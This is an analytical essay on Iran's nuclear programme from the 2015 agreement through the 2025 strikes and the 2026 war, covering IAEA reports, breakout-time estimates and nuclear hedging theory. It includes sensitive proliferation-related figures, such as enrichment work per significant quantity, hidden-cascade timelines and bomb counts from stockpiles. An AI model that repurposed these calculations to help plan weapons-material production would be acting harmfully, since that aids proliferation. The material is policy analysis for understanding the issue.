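President Obama himself made part of the most damaging criticism of the agreement. Defending the outline deal in April 2015, he said that in years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero" (quoted in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*).

The public annex did not show how quickly this would happen. The details were in a confidential enrichment plan that Iran gave the IAEA and the Associated Press obtained in 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security saw a copy and published the contents. From year 11, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines. By the end of year 13, in January 2029, it would also have one full cascade each of two newer models, the IR-6 and IR-8. The Institute put the total capacity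 at 14,567 SWU a year, about three times the earlier level, and divided the official twelve-month breakout time by three to get four months. The formula used above gives 3.7 months.

Under the plan, Iran's overall capacity would grow in years 11 to 13. Some supporters had expected otherwise. *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says that limits on advanced machines would keep capacity the same in those years.

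Breakout time would fall "almost down to zero", as Obama put it, only if Iran installed still more centrifuges. Iran said it wanted 100,000 SWU a year at some point after year 13. With that capacity and the 300 kg limit still in force, breakout would take about 16 days. Once the stock limit ended in January 2031, Iran could keep as much low-enriched uranium as it wanted, and breakout would take about five days. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Program* gives a similar estimate of a few days or weeks after year 15. These figures assume that Iran could build the machines, and the Institute itself doubted that the advanced models would work well.

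Supporters replied that the alternative to temporary limits was probably no limits at all. *Uranium* argues that without an agreement, Iran could have reduced its breakout time to weeks or days much sooner, and that the deal delayed this. Some monitoring would also have continued into the 2030s, and the ban on weapons research had no end date.

That is a reasonable defence of accepting the deal in 2015, but it does not answer the criticism. The agreement closed the compliance gap for 10 to 15 years. After that the gap would reopen, because Iran would be free to build a much larger enrichment programme and would no longer be under sanctions for it. Whether this was a good bargain depended on what would change by 2031. Iran might have come to want a bomb less, or other governments might have negotiated new limits, but the agreement required neither.

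### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement and began restoring American sanctions. He objected to the expiry dates, and to the absence of limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. He did not have a breach of the uranium limits to point to. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping them, and the Arms Control Association notes that in January 2019 Dan Coats, Trump's own director of national intelligence, still gave an assessment similar to the 12-month figure. Iran waited a year before it announced that it would exceed the limits in stages unless the remaining parties made up for the sanctions, as JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) describes. (JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, opposed the deal.)

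The withdrawal left the one-year design untested. Iran had not raced for a bomb, so nobody learned whether inspectors would have caught it in time or whether governments would have acted. The critics' prediction about the expiry dates was also untested, because the first big reduction in limits was still almost eight years away. Iran did accept tight, countable limits for more than three years, until 2019, including one year in which it received much less than it had been promised.

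It also exposed a risk that breakout time does not measure. The agreement had a quick way to punish Iran for leaving, but if the United States left, Iran's only comparable remedy was to stop keeping the limits. The text recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds for doing so. Storing the centrifuges instead of destroying them made that threat credible. The stored machines were a weakness, as critics had seen from the start, but Iran would have been less likely to sign without some way to respond to a broken promise.

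Returning to the 2015 limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, estimated 4.8 to 6.5 months under a revived agreement, depending on which centrifuges Iran used. They also work for JINSA, but strategicsimplicity, who defends the original deal, gets a similar result of four to five months from newer data. In that model, Iran starts with the same 5,000 SWU and 300 kg stock as in 2015, but it can install six cascades a month instead of two, and each machine does about six times as much work as an IR-1.

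## Iran from 2019 to June 2025, close to a weapon without building one

On 8 May 2019, a year after the United States left the 2015 agreement, Iran began to abandon the agreement's limits. By June 2025 it held enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs, by the usual count. It could have enriched enough of this uranium to weapons grade for a first bomb within days. American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

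### Six years of escalation

In the summer of 2019 Iran let its stock of low-enriched gas grow past 300 kg and began enriching to 4.5 percent instead of 3.67. That autumn it resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it abandoned all limits on the number of centrifuges, according to *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025). These steps were easy to reverse. Iran told the IAEA about them in advance and said it would return to the limits once it got the promised sanctions relief. By June 2020 breakout time had fallen from a year to between three and six months, but the Arms Control Association saw the steps as an attempt to gain leverage and saw no sign of a rush for a bomb.

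Iran took the larger steps after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led its old weapons programme, in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and an end to the extra inspections unless Iran received sanctions relief. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it also blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent.

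On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying its additional protocol and the agreement's special monitoring. Some IAEA cameras kept running, but Iran held on to the recordings. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it over undeclared uranium, Iran removed the monitoring equipment. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its quarterly report of 31 May, states that the agency had therefore permanently lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and rotors and how much uranium ore concentrate Iran had produced.

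Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, and they were at Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked. Because they could weigh the enriched uranium the plants produced, they knew fairly precisely how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had. They knew much less about how many centrifuges it might have stored elsewhere.

By February 2025, Iran's declared enrichment plants held about 20,600 centrifuges, about 13,355 of them advanced, with a total capacity of about 58,800 SWU a year (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). That was 13 times the capacity the 2015 agreement allowed. Centrifuges with about three quarters of this capacity were enriching uranium.

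The table gives Iran's two most enriched stocks of uranium gas, counting only the weight of the uranium. The last row is an estimate, because the attack began before inspectors could finish checking the figures.

| Date | Enriched up to 20 percent | Enriched up to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2024 | 712 kg | 122 kg |
| 26 October 2024 | 839 kg | 182 kg |
| 8 February 2025 | 607 kg | 275 kg |
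| 17 May 2025 | 275 kg | 409 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 184 kg | 441 kg |

Iran's 60 percent stock more than doubled in under eight months, mostly because on 5 December 2024 it began feeding two cascades at Fordow with 20 percent gas instead of 5 percent. Output there rose nearly sevenfold, and later passed 34 kg a month. But Iran was using up its 20 percent stock much faster than it could replace it. Albright and colleagues calculated in March 2025 that Iran could keep up the new pace for only about six months.

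The increase came mainly from material Iran already had, which it enriched further, to one stage closer to a weapon. Multiplying each stock by its enrichment level gives a combined uranium-235 content of about 277 kg in October 2024 and 301 kg in June 2025, a rise of only 9 percent.

That saved little time at Iran's declared plants. Starting from 60 percent uranium instead of 20 percent saves about 225 SWU per significant quantity. The centrifuges enriching in February 2025 supplied about 120 SWU a day, so the saving was roughly two days per bomb. The higher starting enrichment would matter much more at a small secret site. A hidden cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges would need about three months per bomb with 20 percent feed and 20 days with 60 percent feed, if each machine supplied the 6.6 SWU a year that Lincy and Milhollin assume.

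### Why officials speak of ten bombs

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), in its September edition, put the 60 percent stock on 13 June at 440.9 kg. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could in theory be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Kurdistan24's *'Urgently Needs to be Addressed'*. His figure matches a simple calculation with the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235:

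440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235, and 264.5 ÷ 25 = 10.6

This counts all the uranium-235 in the stock, but some would end up in the waste if Iran enriched the stock to 90 percent. Different assumptions about the waste and the size of the bomb give estimates from nine to 13 bombs.

| Counting rule | 60 percent uranium needed per bomb | Bombs from 440.9 kg |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA quantity, no further enrichment | 41.7 kg | 10.6 |
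| IAEA quantity enriched to 90 percent, with 20 percent left in the waste | 48.6 kg | 9.1 |
| Albright and colleagues: 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | 39.5 kg | 11.2 |
| Lincy and Milhollin: 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, with 1 percent left in the waste | 33.6 kg | 13.1 |

Lincy and Milhollin wrote that Iran's May stock could fuel up to eight warheads. By their own rule, the 408.6 kg Iran then had was enough for 12, so they had probably not updated the number since February, when eight was right. They assume that a weapon has 16 kg of uranium in its core, as in a design that circulated on the black market, and that about a fifth of the metal is lost in shaping. They also cite experts who think a moderately skilled team could use as little as 7 kg if it accepted a smaller explosion.

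### From a year to less than a week

Breakout estimates fell along with the remaining work, but their authors did not all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | Stock used | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association | June 2020 | Enriches low-enriched uranium to weapons grade | 3 to 6 months |
| Albright and Burkhard | May 2022 | Builds a crude bomb directly from 60 percent uranium | Zero |
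| Albright and colleagues | February 2025 | Uses only Fordow, 25 kg per bomb | First bomb in under a week, seven in three weeks |
| Lincy and Milhollin | May 2025 | Uses Natanz and Fordow, 20 kg per bomb | Five bombs in about a week, eight in under two |

*Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) put breakout time at zero because Iran had just accumulated 43.1 kg of 60 percent uranium, slightly more than one significant quantity. A weapon can be made from uranium at that level, but it would be larger and heavier than one made from weapons-grade uranium, and so harder to put on a missile. Lincy and Milhollin thought Iran was unlikely to build one because enriching the uranium further took so little time. The estimated breakout time to weapons-grade uranium in 2022 was a few weeks.

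Iran's breakout time in 2025 seems to have been under a week. That May, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week." In theory, the centrifuges at Fordow could have produced one significant quantity in two or three days, not counting time lost to changing the pipework and to broken machines. The difference between three days and seven mattered little in practice, because the IAEA's board would have needed longer than either to meet and act.

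Iran also no longer needed its stock of enriched uranium for a short breakout time. The centrifuges enriching in February 2025 could have made a bomb's worth from natural uranium in about six weeks. So shipping the stock abroad, one of the most useful parts of the 2015 agreement, would not by itself have brought breakout time back close to a year.

### Which rules Iran broke

The 2015 agreement, the safeguards agreement and the NPT itself set different rules, and the same conduct could break one and comply with another.

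| Conduct | Under the 2015 agreement | Under the safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stock, higher enrichment, more and better centrifuges | Beyond the limits, though Iran claims a right to respond to the US withdrawal | Allowed if Iran declares the material and admits inspectors |
| Ending the additional protocol and removing cameras | Contrary to Iran's commitments, with the same defence | Allowed, since Iran never ratified the protocol |
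| Refusing to give early notice of new plants | Contrary to Iran's commitments, with the same defence | A breach according to the IAEA, which Iran denies |
| Failing to explain uranium at undeclared sites | Not one of the enrichment limits | A breach |
| Barring experienced inspectors | Outside the enrichment limits | A right Iran has, though the IAEA says Iran used it to weaken inspection |
| Officials talking about building a bomb | No breach | No breach |

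Iran defends exceeding the 2015 limits by citing paragraphs 26 and 36 of that agreement (Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Paragraph 26 contains Iran's warning about renewed sanctions, and paragraph 36 allowed a participant to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if the dispute procedure did not settle its complaint. Britain, France and Germany rejected Iran's use of these paragraphs, and in January 2020 began the dispute procedure against Iran.

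Iran had the stronger case in 2019, because it was keeping to the uranium limits when the United States withdrew and neither paragraph required a proportionate response. The defence explains less well why Iran needed uranium enriched to 60 percent. By May 2025 it had put only 1.6 kg of that uranium into targets for irradiation in its research reactor, the kind of use it had cited when production began. Howard Solomon, the American chargé d'affaires in Vienna, told the IAEA's board that enrichment to this level had "no valid civilian application", as Iran International reported in *Iran's 60% enrichment has no civilian justification, US tells IAEA board* (2025).

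Iran and the IAEA disagree over modified Code 3.1, a safeguards rule that requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and now calls it a voluntary measure tied to the 2015 agreement. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend it unilaterally. Without the rule, Iran would return to the 180-day notice requirement that applied when it built Natanz in secret.

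The IAEA treated the 60 percent stock as lawful under safeguards. Grossi told reporters on 9 June 2025 that enrichment "per se is not a forbidden activity" but that Iran's accumulation so close to weapons grade could not be ignored (TRT World's *Iran's uranium enrichment levels 'very close' to weapons grade* (2025)). Iran could also cite the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 that the country's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, though this is narrower than the "broader conclusion" Japan receives.

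### The non-compliance finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline.

The board based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, not on enrichment levels. It states this ground in the third numbered paragraph of the resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). None of the 13 numbered paragraphs mentions an enrichment level. The growing stock of highly enriched uranium appears only in the preamble, where the board notes Grossi's concern about it.

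The agency had concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, were part of a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept undeclared material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018, then moved it to an unknown location. Inspectors also could not account for some of the uranium that a Tehran laboratory had used in metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000. Nobody outside Iran could tell whether this material had been used up, mixed into declared stocks or was still hidden.

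Iran replied that the board had closed the file on its past work in 2015, that the evidence came from Israel, and that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites. The board did close an inquiry into past weapons research in 2015, but a state still has to account for its uranium whenever inspectors find traces it never declared. Kelsey Davenport makes this point in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Iran's objection to Israeli intelligence as a source is fair, but inspectors found the uranium particles in samples they took themselves. Iran called sabotage the most likely cause but gave no explanation that the agency found technically credible.

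The compliance gap is unusually clear here. The board could find Iran in breach for failing to account for material from a programme more than twenty years old, but it had no rule against Iran's declared stock of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The two issues affect each other, because if the IAEA cannot account for old material, it cannot say that nothing is hidden now. The board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. This meant that assurance was missing, but several governments and news reports treated it as evidence of a bomb programme.

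Iran announced the same day that it would open a third enrichment site and install better centrifuges at Fordow, as DW reported. Iran invited inspectors to examine the design of the new plant at Isfahan. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled when the Israeli attack began that morning.

### What intelligence agencies thought Iran intended

American intelligence agencies made much the same judgment for 18 years. Their National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007 concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate to high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop a weapon. In 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran's nuclear decisions followed "a cost-benefit approach", which gave other governments a chance to influence them. He gave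 a similar assessment in 2016.

Until mid-2024, American agencies regularly stated that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable device. Lincy and Milhollin note that the agencies then dropped this statement. In its place, the agencies said that Iran had undertaken activities that better positioned it to produce a device if it chose to. In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported that, according to American intelligence, a group of Iranian scientists was exploring a faster, cruder route to a weapon.

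Even so, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that a long taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public had eroded, which had probably emboldened those in the government who wanted one. In May 2025 the IAEA reported no credible indications of an undeclared structured programme still under way. That finding deserves only modest weight, because the agency had lost its right to visit undeclared sites four years earlier.

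Israel had disagreed from the beginning. In December 2007 its defence minister, Ehud Barak, said that Iran had probably resumed its weapons programme after a pause. In June 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the attack by saying that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons, and could have a weapon within months. The Israeli military said Iran had made concrete progress on weapon components. American officials who had seen Israel's evidence told several newspapers that it did not show that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

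The Institute for Science and International Security takes a view closer to Israel's. Albright and Burkhard argue that in 2003 Iran made its weapons effort smaller and better hidden rather than ending it, and concentrated on learning to enrich uranium, which had been its biggest bottleneck. In March 2025 Albright and colleagues wrote that weapons work was "steadily making progress, out of sight of the inspectors". They thought Iran could test a device or deploy a crude weapon within about six months.

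Both camps accept that Iran had an organised weapons programme before 2003 and that some relevant research continued afterwards, and they use the same figures for the uranium. They disagree about whether the later research amounted to a programme and whether anyone had ordered a bomb. Such research leaves few traces, so outsiders can easily miss it or read too much into it. The American judgment was about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and it could be correct even if Iranian scientists were shortening the time it would take to build one later.

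### Hedging as a strategy

If the American judgment was right, Iran was within a few weeks of having the material for a bomb for about three years and did not go further. The theory of hedging tries to explain why a government would spend so much to get that close and then stop.

Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, gave the standard definition of nuclear hedging in "Never Say Never Again" (*International Security*, winter 2002–03). A hedging state maintains, or appears to maintain, a viable option to acquire nuclear weapons with its own technology within several weeks to a few years. The appearance matters because a government can get some of the benefits if others merely believe it has the option. John Carlson, who formerly ran Australia's safeguards office, sets a stricter test in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*. He expects a hedger to be enriching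 uranium, doing at least some weapons work and developing suitable missiles, but concedes that outsiders may see only a fuel programme with no clear civil purpose.

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, separates several kinds of hedging. A government may acquire the technology and leave open whether to build a weapon. It may want insurance against a particular event, such as losing an ally's protection. Or it may deliberately stay near the threshold because its leaders have not agreed to go further, which he calls hard hedging. He distinguishes these from sprinting openly for a bomb and from hiding the work. Before 2003, Iran hid its work. After foreigners exposed Natanz and Fordow, hiding became riskier, and staying openly near the threshold became relatively more attractive.

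One benefit is bargaining leverage. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) argues that a government can demand concessions in exchange for not building a bomb. It has to convince the other side both that it will build one if refused and that it will stop if it gets the concessions. The best bargaining position is an intermediate level of technology, because a state with too little can't make the threat believable, and a state with too much could resume so quickly that its promise to stop isn't believable.

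Iran's early behaviour fits this well. Its steps in 2019 and 2020 were public, gradual and reversible. It slowed production of 60 percent uranium in mid-2023, during quiet talks with Washington over prisoners and frozen funds, and raised it again late that year. In November 2024 it agreed with Grossi to address its highly enriched uranium, but Iran's mission said the board's censure a few days later ended the plan. The big increase at Fordow began two weeks after that vote.

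By then Iran had probably gone past Volpe's best position. Albright and Burkhard were already arguing in 2022 that another agreement was hardly worth having, since "what Iran takes apart, it can put back together quickly". Volpe would predict this objection, because extra centrifuges strengthened Iran's threat but made its promise to stop worth less.

Being close to a weapon may also deter other states. In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Matthew Fuhrmann of Texas A&M University describes three ways a state without a bomb might do this. It can threaten to build one if attacked, threaten to retaliate later with a weapon it does not yet have, or leave an opponent unsure whether it already has one. A 2010 Pentagon report, cited by the Arms Control Association, called Iran's willingness to keep the nuclear option open a central part of its deterrent strategy. Iranian officials increasingly spoke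 of it that way too. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would have to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened.

Hedging also has milder consequences than a dash. A government caught racing to make weapons-grade uranium would be breaking the NPT and inviting an attack on the plants it was using. It would probably also lose the support of Russia and China, which both sided with Iran in the June 2025 vote. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever openly diverted inspected material and dashed for a weapon. Enriching to 60 percent gave Iran most of the speed of a dash with less punishment, though years of sanctions and sabotage still did it serious harm.

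### Other explanations for the delay

Technical limits cannot explain why Iran stopped at 60 percent, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to 90 percent. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow took samples that contained particles enriched to as much as 84 percent. The IAEA later verified that Iran had not accumulated uranium above 60 percent, so the particles probably came from a fluctuation in the cascades or a brief experiment.

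Iran's ability to build the rest of the weapon is much less certain. CNN reported in June 2025 that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a bomb and deliver it to a target. The Institute thought a crude device would take months. If the longer estimate was right, Khamenei may never have had the option described in hedging theory, of getting a working weapon within a few weeks of ordering it. Iran chose to keep its uranium below weapons grade. Its lack of a usable warhead may also have been a choice, or it may have been due partly to technical limits.

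Fear of attack is a better explanation, but it is hard to separate from hedging, since the risk of being attacked during a dash for a weapon is one of the main reasons to hedge. It explains why Iran refused to cross the obvious line at 90 percent, but not everything Iran did below that line. A government mainly concerned with avoiding an attack would hardly have responded to sabotage at Natanz by starting to enrich to 60 percent, or to a board censure by multiplying output.

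There is also good evidence that the government was divided. President Hassan Rouhani's administration opposed the 2020 law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent, because it expected the law to hinder diplomacy. Khamenei had publicly called nuclear weapons a grave sin, and Iran's mission still cited his religious ruling in June 2025, but by then other officials were openly debating whether the country needed a bomb. Both those who wanted a deal and those who wanted a weapon could accept more enrichment, since it gave Iran something to trade and brought it closer to a bomb. Iran could have drifted towards the threshold without anyone having a strategy, although Khamenei had the final say and could have stopped it.

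Iran may also have been building a bomb slowly, delaying whenever the risk was too high. Outside observers could not distinguish this from hedging until the last step. The pause in 2023 counts against this explanation to some extent, because a government determined to build a bomb gains little by slowing production when it already has enough material for one. On the whole, the evidence supports hedging, at first mainly for leverage over sanctions. By late 2024, Israel had badly damaged both Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and Iran's own air defences, and the nuclear option probably mattered more as a substitute for the protection they had given.

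### What data on latent states show

To test whether latency benefits states, researchers have compared those that have enrichment or reprocessing plants with those that do not. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published the usual dataset in 2015, covering plants built since 1939. Their first analysis suggested that states with such plants were less often the targets of military disputes. In a later book, Fuhrmann also finds gains in deterrence and influence, but he warns that latency can provoke arms races and preventive attacks. He argues that the benefits are more likely when a government shows restraint about building a weapon.

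Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more sceptical in "The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency" (2017). They found little sign that latency protects a state from military challenges as actual weapons might. Part of the disagreement comes from which facilities researchers count, since a laboratory that once separated a few grams of plutonium and a plant with 20,000 centrifuges both give a country some latency.

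In a 2010 article, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks against nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments were more likely to attack a programme, or to seriously consider attacking it, if they had recently fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. Iran and Israel exchanged direct missile and air strikes twice in 2024, so by 2025 Iran met all three conditions.

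These studies are weak evidence about Iran in particular. In 2015 Carlson counted only ten states without nuclear weapons that had demonstrated enrichment or reprocessing. Several, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, were under American protection, which may have done more to keep them safe than their centrifuges did. Very few latent states are, like Iran, enemies of a stronger military power, so an average over all latent states mostly reflects states that don't face such an enemy.

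## Iran since June 2025, with war and without full inspection

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. The attacks stopped all known enrichment in Iran and ended the inspections through which other governments had known, almost to the kilogram, how much enriched uranium Iran had. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. By early December, the three countries had still not reached a settlement, and IAEA inspectors had not seen the uranium for almost 18 months.

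### What the June 2025 strikes hit

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, lists seven declared facilities that held nuclear material and were affected by the 2025 attacks. They are the underground plant at Fordow, two enrichment plants at Natanz, and four plants at Isfahan that convert uranium or make fuel. The attacks also hit the unfinished reactor at Arak. They did not affect thirteen other declared facilities, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran.

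Officials disagreed about the damage. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A preliminary American intelligence report estimated that they had set the programme back a few months, and found that Fordow's entrance had collapsed but its underground structure had survived, according to The Durango Herald's *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*. In 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, also used "obliterated" in written testimony and added that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability, as NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports. In an interview reported by Iran International, Grossi called the programme severely damaged but said Iran still had the knowledge and material for "a few nuclear weapons".

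These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some describe the plants and others the uranium. A centrifuge hall is large, fixed and full of delicate machines, but the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent fits into small steel cylinders that a truck can carry. Iran kept much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. In October 2025 Grossi said most of it was still at Isfahan and Fordow, with some at Natanz, according to Israel National News. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments still believed most of it was intact (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*).

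The damage at Isfahan may also have lengthened the later step of turning enriched uranium gas into metal, since the plants there had some of the equipment for it. But a workshop that makes enough metal for a few bombs can be small, so this damage is a weaker obstacle than the loss of thousands of centrifuges.

### How inspection stopped

The IAEA halted its work when the attack began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, for their safety. On 25 June, 221 of the 223 members present in Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, according to the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar. The law's conditions for resuming cooperation included a guarantee of Iran's right to enrich uranium at home, as well as the safety of nuclear sites and scientists.

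Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned that autumn to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones.

By then Britain, France and Germany had started the 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions under the 2015 agreement. They gave notice on 28 August (UN News 2025), and six old Security Council resolutions came back into force in late September. These order Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. Any enrichment by Iran is therefore a violation, which closes the compliance gap on paper for Iran. Iran, Russia and China deny in a joint letter to the Security Council that the resolutions have returned (Rudaw). The IAEA cannot check whether Iran obeys them.

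On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

### The 2026 war and the referral

Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026); his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

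The IAEA's June report indicates that attackers struck nuclear sites again in this war, though the agency recorded nothing comparable to the destruction of June 2025. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, to other buildings on that site, and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. A heavy-water plant near Arak was severely damaged, but it does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards. AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News, also reported that the war hit nuclear facilities, while other news accounts mention only the strikes of 2025. Iran says that later attacks, in the summer of 2026, also hit safeguarded facilities.

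Heavy fighting wound down in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would deal with the enriched uranium, for instance by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. This chronology comes from the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November.

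On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral rested on the board's June 2025 finding that Iran was in non-compliance, not on a new discovery. The agency's statute had required the referral since that finding, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The board had waited more than a year to give Iran time. Russia and China tried to prevent the Council's 27 October meeting but failed, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Either country could veto any new penalty.

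### What the IAEA can and cannot say

The IAEA's figures all date from 13 June 2025, when it estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium in gas form, including 6,024 kg enriched to no more than 5 percent. The IAEA cannot say how much of any of this still exists, where it is, or how far Iran has since enriched it. The agency's planning goal is for inspectors to check unirradiated highly enriched uranium about once a month.

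The agency knows still less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had planned to visit on the day the 2025 attack began. Its November report, quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, says it does not know exactly where the plant is, what its status is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in the tunnels where Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*. Satellites have recorded regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency worries about Iran moving uranium towards the plant, but the vehicles could also belong to guards, repair crews or people sealing an entrance.

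Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility. This is useful evidence about Natanz and Fordow, where satellite images would show the cranes, power lines and large amounts of concrete needed for rebuilding. It is much weaker evidence about a plant whose location the agency does not know, because the images would not show centrifuges inside a mountain.

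The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi, who wrote in November that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The IAEA has not reported that Iran diverted any of its declared stock. Iran would keep inspectors away if it were secretly making bomb material, but also if it only feared another air raid on its uranium, so the refusal is little evidence for either explanation. It does mean that the IAEA can no longer provide the assurance that safeguards exist to give, which is that declared material has not been diverted.

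Some of that loss may be permanent. Suppose inspectors return, dig out the cylinders and find a tenth of the 60 percent uranium missing. That would be 44 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. A bomb might have burst the missing cylinders, rubble might cover them, or Iran might have taken them away in the first week. Inspectors could look for contamination and compare records, but they no longer have the continuous record from seals, cameras and visits that would rule out removal by Iran.

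### Why breakout estimates now range from zero to years

Before the strikes, analysts could argue about whether Iran's breakout time was three days or seven, because they knew how much enriched uranium and how many centrifuges Iran had, and roughly how well the centrifuges worked. Now they have to guess at both the uranium and the centrifuges.

The table shows how much the answer depends on those guesses. It first assumes one hidden cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, as in the earlier estimate, and then ten such cascades. Ten would need 1,740 centrifuges, equal to 13 percent of the advanced centrifuges at Iran's declared plants in February 2025. The work figures assume the same waste levels as before, with 0.711 percent for the 5 percent stock.

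| Starting material Iran can reach | Work for one significant quantity at 90 percent | One hidden cascade | Ten hidden cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 62 SWU | 20 days | 2 days |
| 20 percent | 287 SWU | 3 months | 9 days |
| 5 percent | about 1,200 SWU | a little over a year | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Natural uranium | 5,360 SWU | 4.7 years | nearly 6 months |

These times start when the centrifuges are running and the uranium is connected to them. If Iran first has to tunnel through rubble or assemble a plant, that time must be added. If it has no working centrifuges, the table does not apply until it builds some. But if Iran settled for a crude bomb made directly from uranium enriched to 60 percent, its breakout time would still be zero, provided it could retrieve about 42 kg of that uranium.

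Outsiders cannot narrow the range by counting centrifuges, because the IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them. Air strikes wrecked the known plants, which supplied most of the capacity in every earlier estimate, so the capacity left to estimate is the part that inspectors never saw.

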